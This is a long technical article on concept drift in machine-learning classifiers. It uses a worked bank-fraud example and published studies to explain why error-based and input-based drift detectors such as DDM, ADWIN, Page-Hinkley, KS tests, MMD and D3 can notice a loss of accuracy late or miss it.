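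In an invented example, a shop's payments are evenly spread between €0 and €100, and the whole range moves up by €10 a month, so after one month it runs from €10 to €110. The classifier mislabels every payment between €140 and €160 and no others. For four months it makes no mistakes. In the fifth month the range reaches €150 and the error is 10%, and in the sixth it is 20%. The error stays at 20% until the fourteenth month, then falls to zero by the sixteenth.

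The inputs moved at a constant speed, while the error stayed level, jumped, stayed level again and then fell to zero. By the fourth month, 40% of the payments were larger than any in the original data, so a comparison of old and new inputs would have shown a large change while accuracy was still perfect. The comparison would have shown the same change if there had been no weak region ahead. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) illustrates a similar progression in a series of diagrams. The inputs that a model has to classify start far from its boundary and move, batch by batch, towards the region it misclassifies. The labelled data arriving with them show no drift, so a check on those data alone would miss this movement.

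Two shifts in the mix of payments can also delay a loss of accuracy by cancelling each other out. Suppose the bank had a fourth group, D, with the same 30% error as C and 3% of the payments. If C's share grows only as D's shrinks, the overall error doesn't change, because both groups have the same error rate. Once D has disappeared, any further growth in C reduces the share of the easy groups, so the overall error begins to rise even though the drift in C hasn't changed.

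The last route to a later loss involves real drift. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) splits the change in a model's average loss into an effect of the changed inputs and an effect of the changed answers. For error rates, with e_old(x) and e_new(x) as the classifier's chance of error before and after the change in P(y|x), the split is

change in error = ∫ e_old(x) [P_new(x) − P_old(x)] dx + ∫ [e_new(x) − e_old(x)] P_new(x) dx.

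The second integral is zero as long as the drift is purely virtual. If P(y|x) changes later, the integral weights the change in error at each input by the new mix of inputs. When half of group A moved to group B, the bank lost no accuracy, but B grew from 39% to 69% of its payments. If fraudsters then change their methods in group B and the classifier's error there rises from 2% to 12%, the overall error goes up by 6.9 points. Before the move, the same change in fraud would have raised it by 3.9 points.

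## Why the error monitor notices late

An operator sees only the mistakes among payments whose labels have arrived, not the true error rate. When group C grows from 1% to 3% of the bank's payments, the true error rate rises at once from 2.28% to 2.84%. The measured error rate may take weeks to show this, because labels come late, many monitors average new payments with old ones, and a rise this small is hard to tell from chance.

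An error-based detector, which monitors the classifier's mistakes, raises no alarm while a drift is harmless. Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler (2022), in *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation*, count this as the main advantage of such detectors, because it avoids alarms over changes that don't matter. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, list it as a weakness, because the detector may miss a drift that doesn't affect performance immediately. Raising no alarm is right when half of group A moves to group B, but the detector also raises none when a shop's payments are four months into a steady move towards a range that the classifier gets wrong.

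### Telling a small rise from chance

At an error rate of 2.28%, a batch of 1,000 payments contains about 23 mistakes on average, but the count commonly varies by five in either direction. At 2.84%, the average is 28, so a batch with 28 mistakes could easily come from either period.

The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of payments needed in each of two windows, one before the change and one after:

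n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two true rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. For rates of 2.28% and 2.84%, the formula gives about 12,500 labelled payments per window.

The bank could instead count the payments in group C. To detect a rise in the group's share from 1% to 3%, the same formula gives about 765 payments in each window, and they need no labels. Monitoring the error takes far more payments because the required number depends on the square of the change. Group C's share rises by 2 percentage points, but each extra payment in C adds only 0.28 expected mistakes (30% minus 2%), so the error rises by 0.56 points.

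This comparison assumes that the bank already watches group C. If it watched 100 groups and tightened the test to keep the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, it would need about 1,800 payments per window. That is still far fewer than 12,500, but someone must have defined the right group in advance. The bank also can't infer from the count that accuracy has fallen unless it knows from earlier labels that the classifier does badly on group C.

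Larger losses of accuracy are much easier to detect. If C grew to 20% of payments and the error rose to 7.60%, about 260 labelled payments in each window would be enough. Random variation in the measured error is therefore most likely to hide a drift at its start, when acting could still prevent most of the damage.

### How averaging dilutes a rise

Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, introduced the Drift Detection Method in 2004. It treats each prediction as a coin toss that comes up either right or wrong, and takes these steps after each new label:

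1. It updates p, the share of mistakes among all i examples so far, and the standard deviation of that share, s = √(p(1 − p)/i).
2. If p + s is lower than ever before, it stores the two values as p_min and s_min.
3. If p + s reaches p_min + 2 s_min, it gives a warning and starts to store examples.
4. If p + s reaches p_min + 3 s_min, it raises the alarm and trains a new classifier on the examples stored since the warning. If the error falls back before then, it treats the warning as false.

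Suppose the bank has run the method for 50,000 payments at an error of 2.28%. Then s_min is √(0.0228 × 0.9772 / 50,000) = 0.00067, or 0.067 percentage points. The warning line is at 2.41% and the alarm line at 2.48%.

Now the true error jumps to 2.84%. After m more labels, the expected running error is

p = (50,000 × 2.28% + m × 2.84%) / (50,000 + m).

For m = 16,800, the running average p is 2.42% and s is 0.06 points, so p + s just reaches the alarm line. The new payments had an error rate of 2.84%, but they raised the running average by only 0.14 points. This calculation uses expected values, and the actual alarm could come thousands of labels earlier or later by chance.

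A single test comparing the new payments with the previous 50,000, at the 5% level and 80% power used above, would need only about 7,800 new labels. Much of the delay therefore comes from the averaging, although a monitor that checks after every label has to be stricter than a single test to avoid false alarms.

The length of the stable period affects the delay in two opposite ways:

| Payments before the change | Alarm line | New labels until the expected value reaches it |
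|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2.91% | never |
| 50,000 | 2.48% | 16,800 |
| 500,000 | 2.34% | 41,400 |

After only 5,000 payments, the method's estimate of the old error rate is so imprecise that its alarm threshold lies above the new error rate. After 500,000, the estimate is very precise, but the new mistakes barely change the average.

A gradual rise takes even longer to detect, and virtual drift is often gradual. If the error rises evenly from 2.28% to 2.84% over 50,000 payments, the expected value reaches the alarm line about 53,000 payments after the rise began, when the rise is already complete.

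In the original experiments, Gama and colleagues used eight artificial datasets with 1,000 examples per concept, and in most of them the two classes swapped places at each change. A classifier that had been wrong 5% of the time would then be wrong 95% of the time, and the method would need only about 15 examples to raise the alarm. On one of these datasets, it cut a decision tree's final error from 49.0% to 8.1%. These results show that the method works well for sudden, severe real drift, but the experiments didn't include changes as small as a rise of half a percentage point in error.

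### Giving the old data less influence

One way to reduce the dilution is to drop old examples from the average. The Reactive Drift Detection Method does this and then recalculates its statistics, according to Khan and Sadaoui. It uses the same warning and alarm lines.

ADWIN ("adaptive windowing") stores recent results in a window and adjusts the window's length. It tries different ways of splitting the window into an older and a newer part. If the average errors of the two parts differ by more than a threshold, it signals a drift and drops the older part. The window grows while the data is stable. After a change, one of the splits falls close to the point of change, so ADWIN compares an average error of 2.84% directly with one of 2.28%, rather than with a blend of the two.

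Because it makes so many comparisons, ADWIN has to demand strong evidence from each. In its basic form the threshold is

ε = √( ln(4n/δ) / 2m ), where 1/m = 1/n_old + 1/n_new.

Here n is the length of the whole window, n_old and n_new are the lengths of its two parts, and δ sets the tolerance for false alarms. With 50,000 old payments, m can't exceed 50,000 however many new ones arrive. If δ is 0.05, the threshold never falls below 1.2 percentage points, which is more than twice the rise of 0.56 points. ADWIN in this form is therefore unlikely to ever detect the bank's loss. Common implementations would detect it eventually, because they use a lower threshold that accounts for how rare the mistakes are.

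The Page-Hinkley test, based on a method that Page published in 1954 for inspecting factory output, adds up excess mistakes instead of averaging them. It keeps the sum

m_T = Σ (e_t − ē_t − δ),

where e_t is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, ē_t is the average of all results up to that point, and δ is now a small allowance for harmless variation. It raises the alarm when the sum has climbed more than a threshold λ above its lowest value. A long stable period can't dilute the sum in the way it dilutes an average, because the count of excess mistakes effectively starts from the last low point.

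How soon the monitor raises an alarm depends heavily on its settings, though. CapyMOA, a software library for data streams, sets the allowance δ to 0.005 and the alarm threshold λ to 50 by default. In the bank's case, each new payment brings an average of 0.0056 more mistakes than before, which exceeds the allowance by only 0.0006. The running average ē_t also rises, so this surplus is gone after 6,000 payments, when the expected sum has risen by less than 2. With an allowance of 0.001, and without the forgetting factor that the library also applies, the expected sum would rise by 50 in about 12,500 payments, but a smaller allowance also causes more false alarms.

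*A comprehensive analysis of concept drift locality in data streams* (Aguiar and Cano, 2024) compared error-based detectors on 2,760 artificial streams of 100,000 examples each. Labels arrived immediately, and an alarm counted as correct only if it came within 5,000 examples of the change.

| Detector | Drifts detected | Average delay, in examples | False alarms per stream without drift |
|---|---|---|---|
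| Drift Detection Method | 5% | 2,168 | 3 |
| Reactive Drift Detection Method | 26% | 2,027 | 28 |
| ADWIN | 35% | 2,192 | 4 |
| Page-Hinkley | 72% | 1,867 | 12 |
| Early Drift Detection Method | 95% | 15 | 62,914 |

The first two rows give a rough measure of how much dilution impairs detection. Discarding old examples multiplied the share of drifts detected by five and the number of false alarms by ten. The last detector, which tracks the distance between successive mistakes, looks fast only because it raised alarms on most examples. The other detectors were also slower than their average delays suggest, because the averages leave out every drift that a detector missed or took more than 5,000 examples to find.

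Drifts that affected a small part of the data were harder to detect. When only part of one class changed, ADWIN detected 22% of the drifts, with an average delay of 2,728 examples. When the whole class changed, it detected 39%, with an average delay of 1,909. The streams include both real and virtual drift, so these figures don't measure virtual drift alone. But when examples first start to arrive in a region where the classifier is weak, they are also a small part of the data, so this drift should be hard to detect for the same reason.

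No setting seems to avoid the trade-off between late alarms and false ones. Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, tested detectors on streams that included SEA, an artificial stream in which the threshold between the classes moves. At default settings, the Drift Detection Method raised alarms in 80% of the runs where nothing had changed, while ADWIN missed 60% of the changes in SEA. Oda then tried to adjust each detector so that it raised no false alarms on a set of stable streams. Page-Hinkley achieved this only with an alarm threshold so high that it missed every change in SEA, and the Drift Detection Method raised false alarms at every setting tried.

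### Waiting for the labels

Label delay adds its full length to all of this, as Oda confirmed in an experiment.

Suppose the bank handles 1,000 payments a day and labels each one after 30 days. The Drift Detection Method needs labels for 16,800 payments made after the change. The bank takes about 17 days to collect that many payments and another 30 to label the last of them, so the alarm comes around day 47. Detecting the growth of group C takes 765 payments, which the bank could have collected on the first day.

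The drift may continue while the bank waits for labels. If C has reached 20% of payments by day 30, the true error is already 7.60% when the first labels from after the change arrive, but those labels come from a period when the error was still 2.84%. Awad and Sengar measure this problem by dividing the label delay by the length of the drift. They call a ratio of 0.25 safe, 1 a boundary case and 2 unsafe. With a 30-day delay, a change that takes 120 days has a ratio of 0.25, and one that takes 15 days has a ratio of 2. The 15-day change is over before its first label arrives, so an alarm comes too late to catch the transition, although the new labels can still help the bank adapt to what follows.

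Prati and de Faria propose filling the gap by counting each unlabelled example according to the classifier's own class probabilities. If the classifier gives a payment a 5% chance of fraud and labels it genuine, the payment counts as 0.05 of a mistake until the true label arrives. If the classifier is overconfident in the region the inputs are moving into, the estimated error will be too low when the bank needs it to detect a loss of accuracy. In their experiments, the correction recovered the true recall (the share of positive cases found) in some real settings, but was only partly successful for other measures.

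### When the overall error hides the problem

More labels don't help if the overall error hasn't changed. Suppose group C grows from 1% to 3%, and at the same time 28% of payments switch from group A to a new kind of contactless payment that the classifier always gets right. The shares are now 30% for A, 39% for B, 3% for C and 28% for contactless. The error is

0.30 × 2% + 0.39 × 2% + 0.03 × 30% + 0.28 × 0% = 2.28%,

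the same as before. Mistakes in group C have tripled from 30 to 90 per 10,000 payments, but easier payments elsewhere have made up for them. Tracking the error rate within each group wouldn't reveal this either, because the rate in C is still 30%. The bank would have to track how many payments, or how many mistakes, come from C.

A classifier that keeps learning can produce the same effect, because its falling error on common payments can offset a growing number of mistakes in a rare group.

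An average over all payments can also hide a decline in performance on the class that matters most. If 1.4% of payments are fraudulent and the share of fraud that the classifier catches drops from 80% to 40%, the overall error rises by only 0.56 percentage points, the same as before. A bank that tracked the share of fraud caught would need about 20 labelled frauds in each window to detect the drop, or about 1,400 payments rather than 12,500. Prati and de Faria recommend monitoring each class separately for this reason, but they point out that a short window may contain no fraud. The chance of this is about one in four in a window of 100 payments, and the share caught is then zero divided by zero. If the software fills in 0% or 100%, the dashboard shows a jump that has nothing to do with the classifier.

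### When a rise in error doesn't call for retraining

Even a perfectly measured error rate mixes two things. One is the excess error, the gap between the current classifier and the best one available in its model class. The other is the error of that best classifier, which no retraining can remove. The change in the measured error is therefore

change in error = change in excess error + change in best achievable error.

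Suppose again that the best classifier would mislabel 25% of group C and do no better than the bank's classifier on groups A and B. When C grows from 1% to 3% of payments, the best achievable error rises from 2.23% to 2.69%. The bank's error rises by 0.56 points, but 0.46 of those points would occur even with the best classifier, because a larger share of payments is hard to classify. Noisier labels can also raise the best achievable error, even when the inputs don't change.

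Retraining can also become more useful while the measured error stays the same. Suppose that 30% of payments move from group A to a new kind on which the bank's classifier also has a 2% error rate, but a retrained one would make no errors. The measured error stays at 2.28%, so an error-based detector has nothing to detect. But the best achievable error falls from 2.23% to 1.63%, so retraining could now remove 0.65 points of error instead of 0.05.

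Hinder and colleagues prove two results about a classifier that was as good as any in its class before the drift. If the best achievable error in that class has not risen, an increase in the classifier's error means that a better classifier now exists. If the best achievable error has not fallen, a classifier that is no longer the best must have a higher error than before. Both results apply when the best achievable error is constant, and they are the basis of the theorem mentioned earlier, which links a rise in the prequential error to the benefit of retraining. Hinder and colleagues present the theorem as a justification for the common practice of retraining when the error rises, but warn that without a constant best error, the error can rise when retraining would not help, or not rise when it would.

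The condition is hard to check because nobody observes the best achievable error. An operator can estimate the gain from retraining more directly by training a second classifier on recent labels and comparing its score with the current classifier's on the same later payments, since any change in difficulty affects both scores. But this test also needs labels from after the drift, so the operator has to wait for them, as with the error monitor.

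## How much accuracy each kind of drift costs in experiments

In experiments on artificial streams, real drift reduces accuracy more than virtual drift does. This fits the view of many researchers that real drift is more serious because only it can move the true boundary. On streams built from real data, however, both kinds reduce accuracy by about the same amount. Studies that look for the cause of a large loss of accuracy usually find that the correct labels for the same inputs changed, but most of these studies compare data from different places rather than different times.

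### Controlled drift on eleven datasets

To test their 2022 theorems on model drift, Hinder and colleagues ran an experiment that induced each kind of drift separately. They used eight artificial datasets and three real ones, on electricity prices, forest types and the weather in Nebraska. After shuffling the real datasets to remove any drift they already contained, they switched labels to create real drift. For virtual drift, they used a random decision tree to cut the input space into segments. Each dataset then had two input distributions and two labelling rules, which combine into four concepts:

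P_ij(x, y) = P_i(x) P_j(y|x), where i and j are each 0 or 1.

A classifier trained on P_00 faces pure virtual drift when tested on P_10, pure real drift on P_01 and mixed drift on P_11.

The experiment covered eight learning methods, from linear classifiers to random forests, and was repeated 1,000 times. Real drift significantly lowered accuracy in all 88 combinations of method and dataset, and virtual drift did so in 86. The two inconclusive cases were both linear classifiers on the same artificial dataset. Mixed drift lowered accuracy more than virtual drift alone.

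These results show that virtual drift is rarely harmless, but they can't show which kind of drift is worse, because the experimenters chose how many labels to switch. If a region holds a share s of the inputs and the classifier's error there is e, switching all the region's labels makes its correct predictions wrong and its wrong ones correct, so the overall error rises by s(1 − 2e). If e is 5%, the rise is 27 percentage points when the region holds 30% of the inputs and 2.7 points when it holds 3%.

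### Separating the two drifts in real data

A fairer comparison would use drifts that occurred naturally, but two batches from a real stream usually differ in both their inputs and their answers. In their 2026 study, Hinder and colleagues separate the two as follows:

1. They split a real stream into batches where a drift detector finds a change, and shuffle each batch to remove any drift left inside it.
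2. They train a flexible model, such as a random forest, to estimate P(y|x, t), where t identifies the batch. The model thereby learns a separate labelling rule for each batch.
3. They relabel the inputs of every batch according to the rule of every batch, drawing each label at random from the model's probabilities.

Pairing each batch's inputs with each batch's answers turns a March batch and a September batch into four new batches. Starting from March inputs with March answers, a change to September answers alone is pure real drift, and a change to September inputs alone is pure virtual drift. In general, n batches produce n² new ones.

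The new streams are only as realistic as the model that labels them, so Hinder and colleagues recommend checking the model by cross-validation. If the model misses part of a change in how inputs are labelled, the new streams will lack that part. If the September data contain inputs that were absent in March, the model has to extrapolate from the March data to estimate their March labels.

They applied the method to five real-world streams: card fraud, electricity prices, network traffic, forest types and Nebraska weather. All five kept their natural virtual drift. The electricity, forest and weather streams also kept their natural real drift, which they sometimes strengthened by flipping labels in some regions. In the fraud and network streams, the natural real drift was so weak that they used only flipped labels. For comparison, they took five artificial streams with built-in real drift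 and added virtual drift by sampling from different regions of the input space.

In each run, a classifier learned from 400 examples and then faced three test sets of 200 examples each, one with no drift, one with real drift and one with virtual drift. They did this 500 times per stream with five methods: logistic regression, a small neural network, a random forest, a linear support vector machine and nearest neighbours. The score was the Matthews correlation coefficient,

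MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)],

where TP and TN count the correct predictions in the positive and negative class, and FP and FN count the false positives and false negatives. A perfect classifier scores 1 and a random one about 0. If 1.4% of payments are fraudulent, calling every payment genuine is 98.6% accurate, but software conventionally gives it an MCC of 0.

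The study reports how often a classifier scored lower on a drifted test set than on the one without drift. On the artificial streams, both kinds of drift lowered the score in most runs, real drift more often than virtual. On the streams built from real data, both had much weaker effects. There, virtual drift lowered the score slightly more often than real drift for every method except the support vector machine, even though the experimenters had strengthened only the real drift. In the three streams with natural real drift and no flipped labels, virtual drift was worse for all five methods.

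Hinder and colleagues attribute the difference to the simple decision rules in artificial streams. Classifiers also started with much higher scores on those streams, so their scores could fall further. The researchers reject the belief that virtual drift is secondary.

The evidence for that conclusion is limited, because how often accuracy falls is a poor guide to how far it falls. Suppose a classifier is 90% accurate and each test set has 200 examples. The difference between two measured accuracies then typically varies by about 3 points through chance alone. A drift that reduces true accuracy by 1.5 points would lower measured accuracy in about 69% of runs, while drifts that reduce it by 10 and 30 points would both lower measured accuracy in nearly all runs. *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?* describes the result on real data as a marginal increase in loss, but the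 study's published charts show only probabilities. Only three of the five real streams had usable natural drift of both kinds. Each classifier was also trained once and then tested, so the results don't cover classifiers that keep learning, or losses that build up slowly.

### Training on data from both sides of a drift

Both studies also tested whether data from before a drift is still useful for training. In the 2022 experiment, Hinder and colleagues trained classifiers on windows that combined two concepts. These classifiers were almost always more accurate than those trained only on the old concept. When the drift between the concepts was real, they did worse than classifiers trained without any drift, because some labels in the combined window contradicted each other. When the drift was virtual, this second comparison was mostly inconclusive.

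To compare learning methods, they calculated

|(c − v) / (n − c)|,

where v is the accuracy after virtual drift of a classifier trained only on old data, c is the accuracy with the mixed window, and n is the accuracy with no drift. If these are 70%, 85% and 90%, the mixed window has gained 15 points and is still 5 short, so the ratio is 3. If c is only 72%, the ratio is 2/18, or 0.11. Decision trees and nearest neighbours gained most by this measure, and methods that combine many trees gained moderately. Naive Bayes, the perceptron and the linear support vector machine gained nothing. This fits the theory that a flexible model can learn the new region without giving up the old one. The ratio exaggerates differences between the best methods, though, because it grows without limit as c approaches n.

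Hinder and colleagues (2026) started with 400 training examples from the same concept as the test set and added 200 from a drifted one. On artificial streams, the added examples usually lowered the score when the drift was real. For all but one method, they did so more than 85% of the time on over half the streams. When the drift was virtual, the added examples typically helped the neural network, the random forest and nearest neighbours, but hurt the two linear methods.

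On the real streams without flipped labels, the extra examples helped more often than they hurt, even across a real drift. Hinder and colleagues explain that the best models before and after the drift were similar, so the additional data outweighed the contradictions. The benefit is probably larger when the classifier has little data. An operator with 400,000 recent labels would gain much less from another 200,000 old ones, some of which would still contradict the recent ones.

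### Splitting a loss of accuracy between the two causes

Other researchers start with a classifier that has already lost accuracy and calculate how much of the loss comes from each change. Cai and colleagues do this with their "shared" distribution of inputs common to both periods. No one can sample from it directly, so they train a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. Given equal numbers of each, its ideal output is

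π(x) = P_new(x) / [P_old(x) + P_new(x)].

Weighting the old examples by π(x) and the new ones by 1 − π(x) makes both samples follow the shared distribution. Any difference in error between the two weighted samples must then come from a change in P(y|x). The method needs some labels from after the drift, but fewer than training a new model would.

The split is partly a matter of convention. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, use Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. For two causes, the rule calculates each one's effect when it comes first and when it comes second, then takes the average. The order matters in the case where half of the bank's group A moved to group B, and the classifier's error in B then rose from 2% to 12%. The total error rose by 6.9 points:

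| How to split the 6.9 points | Due to changed inputs | Due to changed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Change the inputs first | 0 | 6.9 |
| Change the answers first | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues: average of both orders | 1.5 | 5.4 |
| Cai and colleagues: shared inputs | 1.4 | 5.5 |

Real drift therefore accounts for 57% to 100% of the same loss. All four answers are correct because 3.0 points of the loss occur only when both changes happen together.

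Some methods also mistake virtual drift for real drift. One approach trains a model on each dataset, swaps the models and takes a rise in error as a sign that P(y|x) has changed. But a swapped model may have to predict for inputs it never saw in training. In a test in *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (2026), such a score rose from 0.001 to 0.346 as the two sets of inputs moved apart, even though P(y|x) stayed the same. For credit scoring, *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) proposes testing first whether a different mix of borrowers explains a model's decline, then whether covariate shift does, and attributing the rest to the model itself. Any virtual drift that the first two tests miss then looks like real drift.

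### Where changed answers cause most of the loss

The largest body of evidence for the common view is WhyShift, a collection of tests that Liu, Wang and colleagues introduced in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023). It covers five datasets of census and traffic records, and most of its tests train a model in one state or city and apply it in another. Among 169 pairs in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points, changed answers accounted for over half of the loss in 87.2% (the paper's introduction gives 80%). The study used the method of Cai and colleagues to split the losses of a model based on many decision trees. These are the seven pairs it examines most closely:

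| Prediction | Trained on → applied to | Accuracy lost, in points | Share due to changed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long taxi ride | New York City → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Income above $50,000 | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Recent change of address | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Severe road accident | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
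| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income above $50,000 | Mostly younger → mostly older Californians | 11.2 | 0% |

Liu and colleagues created the last pair artificially by changing the proportions of younger and older people, because the natural comparisons between places contained so little pure virtual drift. Accuracy still fell more for this pair than for the move from California to Puerto Rico.

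*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023, revised 2025), an expanded version of the study, covers eight datasets and 172 pairs and again finds that changed answers are the most common problem.

Other results are more mixed. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) used the same method to separate the causes of accuracy loss in two cases. A model that predicted hospital readmission within 30 days was 70% accurate for patients in general but 53% for those with heart failure, mainly because the inputs differed. An insurance model's accuracy fell from 84% in Nebraska to 66% in Louisiana, mainly because the same inputs had different answers, and income contributed most to that difference.

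### What could reconcile the findings

Hinder and colleagues induced a drift and checked whether accuracy fell, whereas WhyShift selected cases in which accuracy had already fallen by more than 8 points and looked for the cause. If virtual drift is common but usually lowers accuracy by only two or three points, that selection would leave most of it out.

WhyShift also provides more evidence about geography than about time. In its one natural comparison over time among the seven pairs, New York in 2010 and 2017, changed answers accounted for only about 0.8 of the 6.4 points lost. Liu and colleagues report that changed inputs were prominent only in their comparisons over time. This agrees with the 2026 results on real streams, and running a classifier on a stream is usually more like comparing years in one place than moving a model from New York to Bogotá. But one pair of years in one state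 is weak evidence for a general rule.

When a model lacks a relevant feature, a change in that feature's distribution can change how the remaining inputs relate to the label. Liu and colleagues suspected that a missing language feature explained much of the accuracy loss between California and Puerto Rico, where Spanish is the main language. When they added a feature for English proficiency, the loss shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. The same feature made no significant difference between California and South Dakota. Cai and colleagues deliberately left education out of a model that predicted employment. Its accuracy was 70% in West Virginia but 61% in Maryland, where people tend to have more education. A model that included education reached 70% in Maryland too.

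How much of the accuracy loss comes from changed inputs and how much from changed answers depends on the features a model extracts, even when the raw data is the same. Cai and colleagues compared two neural networks that classified land use, trained on satellite images from before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 or later. For an ordinary network, most of the loss came from changed inputs. The other network had learned features that made old and new images hard to tell apart. Those features reduced the loss from changed inputs but increased the loss from changed answers, and the network was no more accurate on the new images than the ordinary one.

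The loss of accuracy also depends on how experimenters induce drift. Oliveira and colleagues measured the severity of several artificial drifts as the share of the input space whose class changes. In their versions of Sine, a stream family that both studies by Hinder and colleagues also use, each real drift changed the class of nearly 90% of the space. Their virtual drifts, for which they counted newly occupied regions as changed, affected 23% to 35%. Real drift should therefore look worse in such a comparison. Oliveira and colleagues expect virtual drift to reduce accuracy about as much as a mild real drift does.

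Virtual drifts also differ in where the loss of accuracy comes from. When Cai and colleagues trained an employment model only on people aged 25 or under, it was 66% accurate for the general population, and most of the loss came from kinds of people who were rare or absent in the training data. When younger people were over-represented, more of the loss came from familiar but harder cases. Cossu and colleagues would call the first drift expansionary and the second zoom-in. An experiment that induces virtual drift by moving the inputs to an unseen region therefore provides little evidence about a stream in which a familiar group slowly grows.

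Apparent drift may also come from differences in how data are recorded. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* describes a hospital readmission model that lost 6.1 points of accuracy when it moved from an academic hospital to one that mainly serves poorer patients. Changed inputs and changed answers had each significantly reduced accuracy for some groups of patients, and the number of emergency visits stood out as a feature in both cases. The two hospitals had extracted this number from their records differently. After the researchers corrected it, changed inputs no longer caused a significant loss of accuracy in any large group.

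## Detecting a change in the inputs without labels

An operator can compare new inputs with old ones as soon as the new ones arrive, even if the labels come much later. The bank could do this by counting the payments in group C, but it would have to know in advance which group to watch. Input-based detectors instead look for a change anywhere in the inputs. Most measure how much a window of recent inputs differs from a reference window of old ones, and raise an alarm if the difference is larger than chance would explain.

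### Testing each feature separately

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares one numerical feature, such as the amount of a payment, in the two windows. For each value x, it takes the share of old payments at or below x, F_old(x), and the same share of new payments, F_new(x). The test statistic is the largest gap between the two:

D = max |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|.

If each window holds n inputs and nothing has changed, the probability of a gap of at least D is about 2e^(−nD²). With 1,000 payments per window, a gap of at least 0.061 has a probability of 5%. But a bank that tested 50 features at that level would get 2.5 false alarms on average each time. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each feature is tested at 0.1% and the required gap rises to 0.087.

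In the earlier shop example, the whole range of payments moves up by €10 a month. After one month D is 0.10, so even the corrected test would usually raise an alarm by then, three months before the classifier makes its first mistake.

The test is much weaker when a small group grows. If group C rises from 1% to 3% of payments, no feature's gap can exceed 0.02, and reaching the corrected threshold takes about 19,000 payments per window, compared with 765 when counting group C directly. At 1,000 payments a day, the bank would still collect that many before the first label arrived on day 30.

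Testing each feature separately also misses changes in how features relate to each other. Suppose half of all payments come from abroad and half happen at night, and the two are independent at first. Later, every foreign payment happens at night and every domestic one during the day. Each feature is still split half and half, so neither test detects a difference.

Some columns cause the opposite problem. In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) inserted known changes into a table of 137.5 million rows from the online retailer Trendyol. The corrected test raised an alarm everywhere, with or without drift, because some columns resembled identifiers. A serial number has a similar effect because every new payment has a higher number than every old one, so D is always 1.

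### Comparing whole inputs

Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares all the features at once. It works as follows:

1. A kernel scores the similarity of any two inputs a and b. A common choice is k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²), which is 1 for identical inputs and close to 0 for very different ones. The operator chooses the width σ.
2. The test averages the similarity within the old window, within the new window and between the two, and computes MMD² = average k(old, old′) + average k(new, new′) − 2 × average k(old, new).
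3. It then mixes the two windows, splits them at random into two new groups and recomputes MMD². After perhaps 999 such shuffles, it raises an alarm if the real value is larger than about 95% of the shuffled ones.

For the foreign and night-time payments, with each feature coded as 0 or 1 and σ set to 1, the average similarity is 0.645 within the old payments, 0.684 within the new ones and 0.645 between old and new. MMD² is therefore 0.645 + 0.684 − 2 × 0.645 = 0.039. Given enough payments, the test detects the change that the separate tests missed.

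It is poor at detecting changes in small groups, though, because MMD² grows with the square of the share of inputs that moved. When C grows from 1% to 3% of payments and A shrinks by the same amount, MMD² equals 0.02² times the MMD² between groups C and A. With this kernel the result can't exceed 0.0008, which can easily be too small to distinguish from the random variation between windows of 1,000 payments.

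The test is also slow because it compares pairs of payments, and two windows of 10,000 payments contain about 200 million pairs. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation by comparing small batches, while Pullu and colleagues used an approximation that avoids comparing pairs. On strong drifts in the Trendyol table, the approximation detected 80.4% of changes and raised false alarms 3.2% of the time. It was unreliable when the changes affected less than 0.6% of rows. These tests compared a constructed label along with the features, so the figures don't show how well a monitor would do with inputs alone.

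### Training a classifier to tell old from new

The Discriminative Drift Detector, or D3, turns the comparison into a classification problem. As *SUDS* (2024) describes it, D3 keeps a window of w(1 + ρ) inputs. The older w represent the current distribution, and the newest ρw represent a possible new one. D3 labels the older inputs 0 and the newer ones 1, then trains a logistic regression to tell them apart. If both parts come from the same distribution, the regression can do no better than chance.

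D3 measures how well its discriminator separates new inputs from old ones by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen new input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen old one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. D3 raises an alarm when the AUC exceeds a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, it would miss the bank's drift. When C reaches 3% of payments, the best possible discriminator has an AUC of only 0.51. When C reaches 20%, the classifier's error has more than tripled, but the best possible AUC is only 0.63.

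Khan and Sadaoui note that D3 is limited to linear patterns. In the foreign and night-time example, its logistic regression detects no change because neither feature has become more common by itself. A decision tree could detect the change, but because it is more flexible, it needs more data to avoid fitting noise.

A detector that is good at one kind of input change may be poor at another. Cerqueira and colleagues compared 14 detectors on seven real datasets, including ABCD(X), which monitored only the features. ABCD(X) ranked first on every dataset when the experimenters abruptly rearranged the feature columns. But its average rank was 12.7 when they removed all inputs above the median of one feature, although this is virtual drift. Most of the other detectors monitored errors and received every label immediately, an advantage they wouldn't have at the bank.

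### Choosing the windows

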